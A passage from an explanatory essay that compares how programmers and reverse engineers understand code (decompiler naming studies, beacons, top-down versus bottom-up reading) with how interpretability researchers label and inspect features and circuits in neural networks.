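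These figures are surprisingly high if two developers agree only about 6% of the time. This is probably partly because real programs are full of conventional names, such as `i` for a loop counter, which the naming experiments left out. Programmers also copy a lot of code, so a tool's training data may include nearly the same function. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool names the unusual variables that a reverse engineer most needs help with.

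*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such names help people understand code. The 40 participants, 30 of them students, all had some experience of reverse engineering. They answered two questions about each of four decompiled functions. They saw each function either as plain output from the Hex-Rays decompiler or as the same output with names and types from DIRTY.

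On average, people who had the recovered names and types were no more likely to answer correctly. They took about 26 seconds longer per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since its margin of error runs from about 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 45% higher. The functions were at most 50 lines long, and the participants had no surrounding program to explore. Names might help more in a large binary, where they influence what people decide to read.

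The average also hides differences between functions. DIRTY seems to have helped with one that joins two file paths, but it did clear harm with one that visits every node of a tree. This function has three parameters: the tree, a second function to call on each node, and some extra data for that function. DIRTY guessed good names and types but attached two of them to the wrong parameters. The important line looked like this in the two versions:

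```c
v5  = a2(a3, a1);      /* Hex-Rays */
ret = (e)(cmp, t);     /* with DIRTY's names */
```

In both versions, the function being called must be whatever stands directly before the brackets that hold the arguments. In DIRTY's version that is `e`, although `cmp` is the usual short name for a comparison function. Almost everyone who saw the Hex-Rays version matched the parameters to their purposes correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong (*p* = 0.01). DIRTY had also replaced a correct type, which identified `a2` as a function, with a wrong one. According to their written explanations, participants who answered correctly had looked at how the code used each variable, while those who answered incorrectly had relied on the names and types.

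Participants still preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's, but their ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. On a function that negates a number, people did better with DIRTY's output but complained about its types. Across the study, those who gave wrong answers tended to rate the suggested types more highly.

### How a feature gets its label

A large sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. The usual automatic method comes from Bills and colleagues (2023). First, software runs the network on a lot of text and collects the passages where the feature is most active. A language model then reads these passages and writes a label describing what they have in common. Finally, a language model receives only the label and some text, and predicts how active the feature will be at each word. The label's score is the correlation between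 these predictions and the real activations.

For example, suppose the model predicts 0, 0, 9 and 1 for four words, and the real activations are 0, 0, 6 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, because the predictions rise and fall with the activations even though the numbers differ. Unlike the exact-match test for variable names, this score doesn't require an original name to compare with. But it depends on the test text, and a poor label can score well if that text contains no examples that would reveal its errors.

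*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years of experience under her belt". Its automatic label was "belt". The label fits every top example, since each contains the word. It would also predict activations well in ordinary text, as long as the text rarely mentions literal belts.

To expose the error, Puri and colleagues have a language model write new sentences from the label alone, and then check whether these activate the feature more than random sentences do. They call the result clarity:

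clarity = |2 × (share of pairs in which the new sentence wins) − 1|

Each pair consists of one new sentence and one random sentence, and the sentence with the higher activation wins. Here is how the test might go, with made-up activations:

| Sentences | Activations |
|---|---|
| Four random sentences | 0.15, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Four written from "belt" | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 6.0 |
| Four written from "having something under one's belt" | 4.8, 5.1, 6.3, 7.0 |

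Three of the sentences about belts describe leather ones, and the fourth happens to use the idiom. They win 0, 1, 3 and 4 of their comparisons, for a total of 8 out of 16 and a clarity of 0. The sentences written from the better label win all 16, for a clarity of 1. In the real case, the label "belt" had low clarity but did well on two other tests that use existing text.

One of those tests, responsiveness, measures whether passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't. The other, purity, ranks passages by activation and checks whether those near the top contain the concept. Purity catches a different error, such as describing another feature as responding to "each" when it responded strongly to that word but also to many unrelated words.

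Puri and colleagues applied their tests to 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The labels came from an earlier project that had trained its labelling model to do well on the prediction score. Many labels with high prediction scores had low purity. The top tenth by prediction score did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Picking the labels with the best prediction scores is therefore not a reliable way to find features that respond to one thing.

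The tests have weaknesses too, because language models also do the rating. With GPT-4o's ratings as the standard, the smaller GPT-4o mini matched them on 93% of passages without the concept, 79% of those that clearly expressed it, and only 45% of those that partly expressed it.

### What activates a feature and what the feature causes

So far, the labels have described inputs. An auditor who wants to know why a model behaves as it does also needs to know what a feature does to the output. Puri and colleagues measure this by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes, and counting how often the text expresses the concept in the label:

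faithfulness = (*R*_best − *R*_off) / (1 − *R*_off)

*R*_off is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and *R*_best is the highest share at any setting. If the share rises from 10% to 40%, faithfulness is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. If it never rises, faithfulness is zero.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a label that describes inputs well but fails to predict effects. One feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B is most active in passages where an AI explains that it is only an AI, so its label is "AI self-disclaimer". Without any intervention, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. The researchers then added the feature's direction to the activations at every word:

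*h*_new = *h* + *c* × *u*

Here *u* is the direction, with length 1, and *c* sets the strength. At *c* = 500, about a third of the typical length of *h*, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. At *c* = 1,000 the disclaimers had disappeared, although the label would lead a reader to expect more of them as *c* increases.

Part of this could be ordinary damage, because a strong enough push in almost any direction makes a model write badly. Only a minority of Qwen's philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in the model Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner evidence. When the researchers weakened it, the model wrote coherent text as "we" instead of the disclaimers. They searched 50 features of Qwen and found no other clean case, so it is unclear how common such switches are.

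Changing one feature at a time can also miss what several do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. With any one of them suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their sentence structure but had placeholders where the content should have been, an effect that the labels would not lead anyone to expect. A strict automatic check found it in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

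Other researchers have found the same gap between inputs and effects on a larger scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Huang and colleagues, who found that even high-confidence explanations of neurons contained little information about what the neurons cause. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features with a clear pattern in their inputs rarely have an equally clear effect on outputs.

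A better label can make an unchanged feature more useful. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared the usual labels with two kinds based on what a feature does to the model's output. Combining all three worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and what effects it has. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaced the labelling method used on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and then used the features to control a model's output. With the new labels, the features worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, although an earlier comparison had found them far worse. Sparse autoencoders may therefore owe some of their poor reputation to their labels.

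### What to show an auditor

No published experiment seems to have compared auditors' conclusions about the same features under different labels. The suggestions below are inferred from the tests of labels and the studies of people reading code. They use the belt feature as an example, with invented details.

| Show with each label | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or effects | "Describes inputs. Effects not tested." | The disclaimer label fitted the inputs but not the effects |
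| Author and evidence | "Language model, from the 20 strongest passages" | The strongest passages may all share an irrelevant word |
| Score and type of test | "Clarity 0.9, purity 0.8" | A label can pass one test and fail another |
| Counterexample | "No activation on 'He bought a leather belt'" | The reader sees at once where the label stops applying |

The feature's number should stay visible too, because different features can get the same label. Wong, Abe and colleagues found the same problem with names in Java projects (*Identifier Name Similarities*, 2025), where `child` could mean a class file in one loop and a directory in the next.

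If a label fails its tests, it is probably better to show only the feature's number. In the tree function, the name `a2` carried no information, so readers had to look at the code, and nearly all of them got the answer right. The wrong name `cmp` gave no sign of uncertainty, so readers had a reason not to check the code.

Wrong labels can do more damage in an audit than wrong names do in a short function. The people who misread `replaceChars` could see all of its code. An auditor with 30,000 features will often search the labels for a word such as "deception" and look only at the results, which leave out any relevant feature with the wrong label. It would be safer to also search the example passages and check which features are active on prompts where the model misbehaves, whatever their labels.

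For the few features that support an important finding, the auditor could read the examples before the label. Avidan and Feitelson's letters group worked in this order, and everyone in that group understood `replaceChars`. This is too slow for routine use, since the same group took more than twice as long over some of the other methods.

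## Beacons: patterns that reveal what a part does

Where names are missing or wrong, an experienced reader can often still guess what a piece of code does without going through it line by line, because something in it looks familiar. Ruven Brooks, who published an influential theory of program comprehension in 1983, called such familiar details beacons. This made-up fragment of C contains one:

```c
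for (i = 0; i < n - 1; i++)
    for (j = 0; j < n - 1 - i; j++)
        if (a[j] > a[j+1]) {
            t = a[j];  a[j] = a[j+1];  a[j+1] = t;
        }
```

The inner lines compare two neighbouring elements and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A comparison and a swap inside a pair of loops is the standard example of a beacon for sorting, and *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) uses it to explain Brooks's theory. Names can be beacons too. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives the procedure name `Sort` as another beacon for sorting.

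A beacon only prompts a guess. According to *Software Comprehension* (O'Brien, 2003), a programmer who notices one expects to find a particular stock piece of code and then looks nearby for the rest of it. In the fragment above, the programmer would check that the loops cover the whole array.

### Swaps in the right and the wrong program

Susan Wiedenbeck tested in the 1980s whether programmers use beacons. She had experts and novices study a sorting program briefly and then write down what they remembered, on the assumption that people remember the parts that helped them understand it. According to Tiemens, the experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines but only 47% of the others. The novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others, though this difference was not statistically significant. They tended to remember the beginning of the program, and the beacon lines were deep inside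 it. The non-beacon lines also included some that contained only a word like `begin` or `end`.

Some experts remembered that the program contained a sort but not which kind. A beacon may therefore be enough to decide whether a part is worth reading, but not to find a defect in it.

Good recall is indirect evidence, since experts might remember a swap because they have seen so many, whether or not it helped them understand the program. Wiedenbeck's later experiments, published in 1991 and summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension studies, changed the programs. In one experiment, some programmers saw a program with its beacons and others saw a version that disguised them. In another, some saw a program with a false beacon, which suggested the wrong function. The programmers described what the program did, rated their confidence and tried to recall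 the code.

Beacons helped with first impressions and reduced how closely programmers had to study the code, while false beacons tended to mislead them about its purpose. It's easy to see how this could happen:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n / 2; i++) {
    t = a[i];  a[i] = a[n-1-i];  a[n-1-i] = t;
}
```

This fragment also swaps elements inside a loop, but it reverses the array. A reader could tell that it isn't a sort because it never compares elements, but may not look for a comparison after recognising the swap. Advanced programmers in the 1991 experiments relied on beacons more than novices did, so experience doesn't obviously protect against this mistake.

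Gellenbeck and Cook (1991) found that meaningful procedure and variable names also act as beacons for a program's purpose. That fits the mistakes people made with `replaceChars`, whose parameter names suggested an ordinary search and replace. But a reverse engineer usually has few or no original names to work with.

### What reverse engineers look for

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent piece of work and asked what had caught their attention. The participants used a wide range of clues when they scanned a part of a program:

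| Clue | Participants (of 16) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to system or library functions | 15 | `GetProcAddress`, which malware often uses to hide its other calls |
| Strings (pieces of text) | 15 | The addresses of well-known websites |
| Control-flow structures | 13 | One variable compared with a series of constants |
| Constants | 11 | The value a function returns if it succeeds |
| Compiler habits | 8 | Opening instructions that only save registers, which a reader can skip |
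| Place in the program's flow | 6 | A clean-up routine that runs after the main function |
| Function prototypes | 5 | The types of a function's parameters |

Eleven participants also used variable names, so some names had survived or somebody had supplied them. The counts show how many people mentioned or demonstrated each clue. They don't measure how reliable each clue is, and somebody who didn't mention a clue may still use it.

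Votipka and colleagues point out that reverse engineers use knowledge that ordinary developers seldom need, such as how compilers behave. One participant, examining a router's firmware, saw code that compared a variable with several constants and returned a different number for each. He guessed that the code was identifying which product it was running on, because he had seen manufacturers write one version of their firmware for several devices. Someone without that experience would have learned much less from the same structure.

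Twelve of the 16 drew conclusions from sequences of clues as well as from single ones. A malware analyst noticed the addresses of several popular websites in a function, then calls that tried to connect to each, and finally a check that made the function return a non-zero value if a connection succeeded. He concluded from the sequence that the malware was testing whether the computer was online. The addresses alone could have been a list of sites to attack or block.

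### How two clues combine

Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, gave a similar example in a conversation that Nanda recorded in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a reverse engineer wants to find the code that a program uses to decompress images. The part of the program that handles input images calls a certain block of code. This is only weak evidence that the block does the decompression, because that part calls plenty of other code too. But the block also does a lot of floating-point multiplication (on numbers with fractional parts), which is common in decompression and rare in most of the program. Yona regards the two clues together as strong evidence.

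Bayes' rule shows how this works. The likelihood ratio of a clue is the chance of seeing it if the guess is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the guess is wrong. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the block has a 5% chance of being the decompressor before any clues, or odds of 1 to 19. If image-handling code calls 90% of decompressors and 30% of other blocks, the first clue multiplies the odds by 3. They become 3 to 19, a chance of about 14%. If 80% of decompressors but only 4% of other blocks do heavy floating-point multiplication, the second clue multiplies the odds by 20. They become 60 to 19, a chance of about 76%.

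The most useful clue is therefore one that rarely appears outside decompressors, even if some decompressors lack it. A clue such as a loop, which appears in every decompressor and in almost every other block, has a ratio close to 1 and is almost useless.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and in this case they may not be. The image handler also calls code that resizes images or adjusts their colours, and that code may multiply a lot of fractions too. If 20% of the other blocks called by the image handler multiply a lot of fractions, the second ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the final probability is about 39%. A reader who treated the clues as independent would then be much too confident. The strength of the second clue depends on how rare it is among other blocks that show the first.

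### What could serve as a beacon in a network

Researchers have found familiar-looking parts in neural networks since they first looked inside them. Barez and colleagues mention edge detectors in the early layers of a vision network, reported in 2014, and neurons in recurrent text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, reported in 2015 and 2016. A pattern is useful as a beacon if it is easy to recognise, recurs in new networks, and usually does the same job there.

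The best-known candidate in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Anna Kowal" and later reaches "Anna" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "Kowal", that the previous word was "Anna". At the second "Anna", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Kowal" more likely as the next word.

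Induction heads are easy to detect. The researcher gives the model a random sequence of word fragments, repeated once, and checks which heads, at each fragment in the second copy, attend to the fragment that followed it in the first. Random text rules out most other explanations for this attention. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports such heads in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters.

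Another recurring pattern appears in arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the small modular-addition network mentioned earlier represented numbers by sines and cosines, which places them around several circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports related structure in three ordinary language models, which represent numbers partly by patterns that repeat with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A period of 10 makes sense for a model that reads decimal numbers, because it tracks the last digit.

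Attribution graphs have added patterns that involve several features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to features that promote the answer "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. After Anthropic released tools for making such graphs in 2025, researchers used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

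Lindsey and colleagues also show how a familiar feature can reveal an unexpected computation. One feature became active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a list of academic references, where the model was working out a journal's publication year from its volume number. A reader who already knew the feature from arithmetic prompts had good reason to suspect a hidden addition.

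### How often the patterns recur

Broad patterns recur more reliably than individual parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the versions, so a reader who has learned what a neuron does in one model can't expect to find its counterpart in another. The models may have more in common than this suggests, because two networks can spread the same feature over different neurons.

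A pattern described in terms of sparse autoencoder features also has to hold despite differences between the autoencoder's training runs.

The published attribution graphs don't show how often a pattern recurs. Researchers tend to choose prompts they expect to produce a readable graph, and the successes in Gemma and Llama show only that similar multi-step patterns can occur in other models. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits, as one of the field's hypotheses.

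### When a familiar pattern does something else

Even a recurring pattern may do a different job in a new setting. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Induction heads help by signalling that "John" has already appeared, rather than by copying whatever followed the first "John". Later heads use this signal to avoid choosing that name. Recognising the induction heads is therefore not enough to understand their purpose in this task.

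The importance of induction heads for learning from examples in a prompt is also less clear than it once seemed. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models and found that heads carrying a compact representation of the task mattered more than induction heads for learning from a few examples, especially in the larger models. Many of the heads that mattered more had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

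The circles in modular addition can mislead in a different way, because networks can use the same representation for two different calculations. If the numbers 0 to 11 are arranged like the hours on a clock, 30 degrees apart, a network could add 2 and 4 by adding their angles, 60 and 120 degrees, to get 180 degrees, which is 6. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks instead average the positions of the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them.

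For 2 and 4, the midpoint lies at 90 degrees. For 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 on a clock, it lies at 270 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the line. But the midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, which is on every such line and therefore doesn't identify the sum. Networks that use this method need more than one circle to handle such pairs.

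A plot of the number representations shows circles in both cases. The outputs differ, because with the averaging method the strength of the answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Small changes in the network's design or starting point could determine which method it learned. Here the beacon correctly suggests modular addition but not how the network does it, much as the experts in Wiedenbeck's experiment recognised a sort without knowing which one.

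### Signature libraries and a catalogue for networks

Reverse engineers use signature libraries, which are collections of fingerprints of standard library functions, to avoid studying the same code twice. Most programs contain such functions, and Votipka and colleagues give the example of someone who works through one before discovering that it is common and publicly documented. IDA Pro's signature system, FLIRT, compares the first 32 bytes of each function with stored patterns, ignoring bytes that change from program to program, such as addresses. If several functions begin alike, it also compares a checksum of later bytes. When it finds a match, it fills in the function's name.

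Some experimental evidence supports giving readers this kind of help. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found that readers understood source code better when they were told which known algorithm it implemented. Earlier evaluations of algorithm-recognition tools had looked only at technical matters such as scalability. The readers had source code and correct information, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with a false match in a binary.

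Nanda suggests something similar for networks. Researchers would choose a behaviour, train a toy model to perform it, work out the mechanism and extract its characteristic patterns. They would then scan a real network for those patterns and treat any match as suggestive evidence.

A network catalogue could not work like FLIRT, however. A FLIRT signature matches because the same library code, compiled the same way, gives nearly the same bytes. Two networks that learn the same task independently have different weights, and even identical neurons can appear in a different order. The closest equivalent to a shared library is a base model that several developers have fine-tuned. For separately trained models, a catalogue entry would have to describe a test, like the repeated random text for induction heads, instead of numbers to match.

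The cases above suggest what such entries might contain:

| Pattern | Quick test | First guess | Known exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Attention on repeated random text | Continues repeated text | Signals a repeated name in GPT-2 small |
| Numbers on circles | Plot representations by period | Does arithmetic with a repeating cycle | Adds angles or averages positions |
| Intermediate fact, such as Texas | Attribution graph | Answers in two steps | A direct route may run alongside |

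The last column matters most, because a catalogue that lists only successes would encourage the mistake that false beacons cause. It would also help to record how often the test finds the pattern in parts that do something else, since that figure is needed to estimate a likelihood ratio.

A match can lead to a more precise check. One of Votipka's participants recognised the encryption in a piece of malware as probably Blowfish, a published algorithm. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the malware's author had modified the algorithm. An auditor who recognises an induction head could similarly test whether copying explains the model's answer by changing the repeated text. In the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the words after the first "John" should change the answer if the head is simply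 copying them. If the answer is still "Mary", the auditor needs another explanation.

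## Starting from a guess or from the details

Programmers can read an unfamiliar program top-down, starting with an idea of what it is for and looking for evidence for or against that idea, or bottom-up, starting with individual operations and grouping them into larger units. Someone who inspects a neural network has the same choice.

### What the theories claim

According to Brooks's theory, which von Mayrhauser and Vans compare with five others, a programmer reading an unfamiliar program begins with a broad guess about its purpose and derives more specific guesses from it. A programmer reading a stock-control program, for example, might reason that it must work out what each item costs and that an accountant would include storage in that cost, so some line should add it. The programmer would then search for that line. Guesses guide the whole process, and readers revise them only when they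 find a problem. They may fail to find code that supports a guess, notice that the same code fits another guess, or be left with code they can't explain.

Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, describes the opposite order. Programmers who are new to a piece of code first divide it into sequences, loops and conditionals, and build up a picture of how it runs before connecting it to the outside world. They first read the line `pcboards = pcboards - sold` as a subtraction, and only later as a drop in the stock of circuit boards after a sale. An idea about the code's purpose can then lead them to revise their picture of how it runs.

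Stanley Letovsky saw readers as opportunists who work in whichever direction seems likely to teach them the most. For example, a reader may know that the program has to prevent duplicate orders but not have found the code that does it. In Letovsky's theory, the reader can leave that gap open while working on something else.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined these ideas after studying programmers at work on large programs. In their model, a programmer reading line by line who notices a swap guesses that the code sorts something and looks for the other parts of a sort. If the search leads to unfamiliar code, the programmer goes back to reading line by line. The model is realistic, but it is hard to prove wrong because it allows a switch at any moment. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments and concluded that the field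 still had no comprehensive model that researchers relied on when designing studies.

### What programmers understand first

Pennington tested her account on 80 professional programmers, half of whom used COBOL and half FORTRAN. Each studied eight 15-line fragments, spending four and a half minutes on each one.

One fragment calculated average order sizes. Its opening lines set a running total to zero and read the first order, and a loop then added each order to the total. If programmers remember code by how it runs, they would store the line that zeroes the total with the other opening lines, but if they remember it by purpose, they would store that line with the one in the loop that adds to the total. Pennington tested this by showing them single lines and asking whether each had been in the fragment, because people recognise a line faster if they have just seen another that they stored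 with it.

On average, the programmers responded 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same sequence than after a line with the same purpose. Among the quarter who understood the fragments best, the difference was 237 milliseconds. Their answers to questions about the code pointed the same way:

| Subject of the question | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
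| Order of execution | Does the program count the last record? | 21% |
| Flow of data | Does the number of clients affect this average? | 28% |
| State of the program | Is this record's number known at the exit? | 30% |
| Purpose | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Fifteen lines without context give a top-down reader little to guess from, so Pennington invited back 40 of the programmers, those with the best and worst scores. They spent 45 minutes studying a 200-line program that a firm used to plan the space for cables in buildings. Again they did best on questions about the order of execution. When they summarised the program, 57% of their statements described its procedure and 13% described its purpose.

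The programmers then had up to 30 minutes to change the program. Afterwards the pattern reversed, and they made the fewest mistakes about data flow and purpose. The extra time may have helped, but the reversal was stronger among those who had to think aloud, which suggests that the task also mattered. Before the task, they had studied the program without knowing what they would need to do with it, a position reverse engineers and auditors are rarely in.

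### Reading everything or only what seems relevant

How much of a program to read is a separate question from where to start. For *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers extending a personnel database. Later researchers usually cite it under another co-author's name, David Littman. The programmers who first traced data through the whole program made successful changes. Those who read only what they thought they needed failed because they missed interactions between distant parts.

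This evidence for systematic reading is weaker than it looks, because the programmers chose their own approach and the better ones may simply have been more thorough. The program was also short enough to read in full, at 250 lines according to Feitelson.

In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) gave 12 experienced programmers a 636-line text formatter, and none of them read it systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of its procedures. Those asked to centre page headers and footers read an overview, guessed where the program printed footers and went there. One guessed that a routine called `puthead` would exist to match `putfoot`. It did, and both routines called a third one, where a single change would centre both headers and footers.

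Participants read closely only when they had found code they needed to change, or when they had no guess or their guess had failed. They generally did well but, like Littman's less successful group, they missed some interactions. Koenemann and Robertson thought participants would have found most of these if they had been able to run the program.

Even in larger programs, where reading everything seems impractical, reading only part of the code can lead to mistakes. In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas gave 38 students six hours to make two changes to a 3,600-line library system. Those who read systematically were more likely to get the changes right. These students too had chosen their own approach, though, and 3,600 lines is still tiny by commercial standards.

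### Conventions and expertise

Top-down reading works best when programmers build things in familiar ways. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, the 1984 work with the misnamed `max` variable, argued that experts know both stock pieces of code and unwritten rules for combining them. For example, programmers use `if` for something that happens at most once and `while` for something that may repeat. This made-up fragment breaks the rule:

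```c
while (balance < 0) {
    send_reminder();
    break;
}
```

The code sends at most one reminder, as an `if` would, but its first line leads an expert to expect several. Soloway and Ehrlich found that experts did significantly better on code that followed the rules, and lost much of their advantage over novices when code broke them. Some of that loss may be due to test items that contradicted themselves, as Feitelson argues about `max`, rather than to unfamiliar structure.

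Siegmund and colleagues (2017) used brain imaging to compare the two ways of reading. Eleven people read short pieces of code in a scanner, and their brains were less active when the code contained meaningful cues. The researchers forced bottom-up reading by scrambling the names, which turned `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into a long nonsense string. Feitelson warns that such strings are distracting and hard to tell apart, so some of the extra brain activity may have come from the nonsense names rather than from bottom-up reading.

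The whole field depends on small studies like this. In their 1995 survey, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment with a program of more than 40,000 lines and two with programs of 900 to 40,000 lines. There is even less evidence about people who read binaries. *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations* (Bryant, 2012) bases a theory of their work on a case study, interviews and observations of four people.

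### Yona's advice and a reply to it

Itay Yona, the reverse engineer whose conversation with Nanda supplied the decompression example, firmly recommends starting from guesses. Yona considers it a waste of time to try to understand a whole program rigorously. Beginners follow every variable from place to place, while experts ask what the code is for, make an educated guess, and look for a few facts that narrow it down. Experts study details only after finding the part that matters, where a vulnerability may depend on something as small as whether a function accepts short or long integers. Yona says that many people never switch to working top-down, and that a mentor helps most by showing them that it is all right to skim and move on.

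One of Yona's examples is finding the code that checks Photoshop's serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, which the program has to call a system function, `MessageBoxA`, to display. The engineer sets the program to pause at every such call and enters a wrong number. When the program pauses, the call stack, a list of the functions in progress, leads back to the check, so the engineer finds it after reading almost none of the program.

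Following a guess can also produce nothing useful, so Yona limits the time he spends on each. He draws a map of possible routes to the goal, picks one and estimates how long it will take. When the time is up, he moves to the next most promising route, even if he still has ideas for the current one. The next route may be one he left earlier, because it is hard to tell while working on a route whether a solution is close.

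When Nanda published the notes, one reader replied that this advice leaves out a stage. The reader borrowed terms from the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes people as moving from loose intuition to rigour, and then to an intuition they can trust. Experts tend to remember only the second change, so they may tell beginners to skip the detailed work that made their own guesses reliable. Yona agreed that knowing the details is critical, but said that most people he had known in the field already had this knowledge and lacked the skill to use it.

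The experiments fit this reply but don't prove it. Karahasanović and colleagues describe a study by Burkhardt and colleagues in which experts read an object-oriented program largely top-down, while novices relied more on following its execution. But the study only shows what each group does. To test Yona's advice, someone would have to teach it to beginners and compare them with a group that spent the same time on details.

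Nanda also agreed with the reply, but was unsure whether interpretability researchers who reason intuitively about networks are at Tao's first or last stage. Guessing may feel similar at both stages, so researchers can't judge which one they have reached by how confident they feel.

### What to expect from a network

Yona tries to think like the programmer who wrote the code and asks which of several reasonable designs that person would have chosen. Nobody made such choices for the inside of a trained network. The bottom-up route is harder as well. Pennington's programmers started from loops and conditionals, which are easy to spot because keywords mark them. A standard transformer applies the same layers in the same order to every input, so the order of execution doesn't help a reader work out what a particular network has learned. Yona also notes that programs represent inputs such as images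 in standard ways, whereas finding a network's representations takes a lot of work.

Training may produce regularities that can take the place of conventions. There is reason to expect networks with similar designs, trained on similar data for the same objective, to arrive at similar solutions. Nanda suggests that researchers take parts of networks apart in full, especially in small networks, until they have a feel for these solutions, and only then make quick guesses about large networks. The notes present this as a conjecture and describe the field as still mostly in the first phase.

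Induction heads and the circular arrangement of numbers give the conjecture some support, because in both cases someone who had studied a small network would have known what to look for in a large one.

The same examples show why such expectations are weaker than a programmer's. Networks can use the same circles for different calculations, and most neurons have no clear counterpart even in another version of the same model. Someone who knows one network well can therefore expect broad patterns, but not details, to recur in the next. If Soloway and Ehrlich are right about experts, that person's advantage will shrink wherever the new network works differently.

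In Yona's hardest cases, a reverse engineer extracts a binary from a router and doesn't recognise the processor, the operating system or the programming language. With no conventions to rely on, the engineer can still form expectations from what the software must do. It must have loops and move data in and out of memory, and if it goes online, some part of it must handle the connection.

This kind of reasoning works for a transformer however it was trained. Suppose a model reads a long letter and correctly names the sender, whose name appears only in the first line. The layers of neurons work on each position in the text separately, so one or more attention heads must have carried information forward from that line. A researcher can look for those heads without a theory of what the network has learned. Starting there seems safer than starting from a resemblance to another network, although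 it only narrows where to look. Koenemann and Robertson's programmers fell back on bottom-up work when they had no good guess, so after that first step a reader of networks should expect to do more of it than a reverse engineer does.

### When a wrong guess fits

The programmers in another experiment had good documentation, and some of them were still misled by plausible guesses. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, asked six professionals to add a command for restoring deleted records to a database program of about 300 lines. The existing routine for deleting a record contained these lines:

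```fortran
STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
IREC = 0
```

According to the documentation, `IREC` held the position of the current record, or zero if no such record existed. One line set it to zero after a deletion because of a shortcut elsewhere in the program. If the user asked for the same person twice in a row, the program reused the old position instead of searching again, and the zero prevented this after a deletion. One experienced programmer reasoned that the position should become zero because the record no longer existed, and didn't discover the shortcut. As a result, the new version ran an unnecessary search whenever somebody restored a record straight after deleting it. Another programmer found the line very confusing, traced its effects through the code and worked out what it did.

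None of the difficulties that make Brooks's readers revise their guesses would have stopped the first programmer. The documentation supported the guess, the programmer saw no other explanation, and the guess seemed to explain the line. The second programmer did better because no easy explanation came to mind.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The first programmer may simply have stopped looking too soon, and we can't tell from Letovsky and Soloway's experiment which of the two happened. Von Mayrhauser and Vans report that experts drop questionable guesses much faster than novices do, but that only helps if something makes them doubt the guess.

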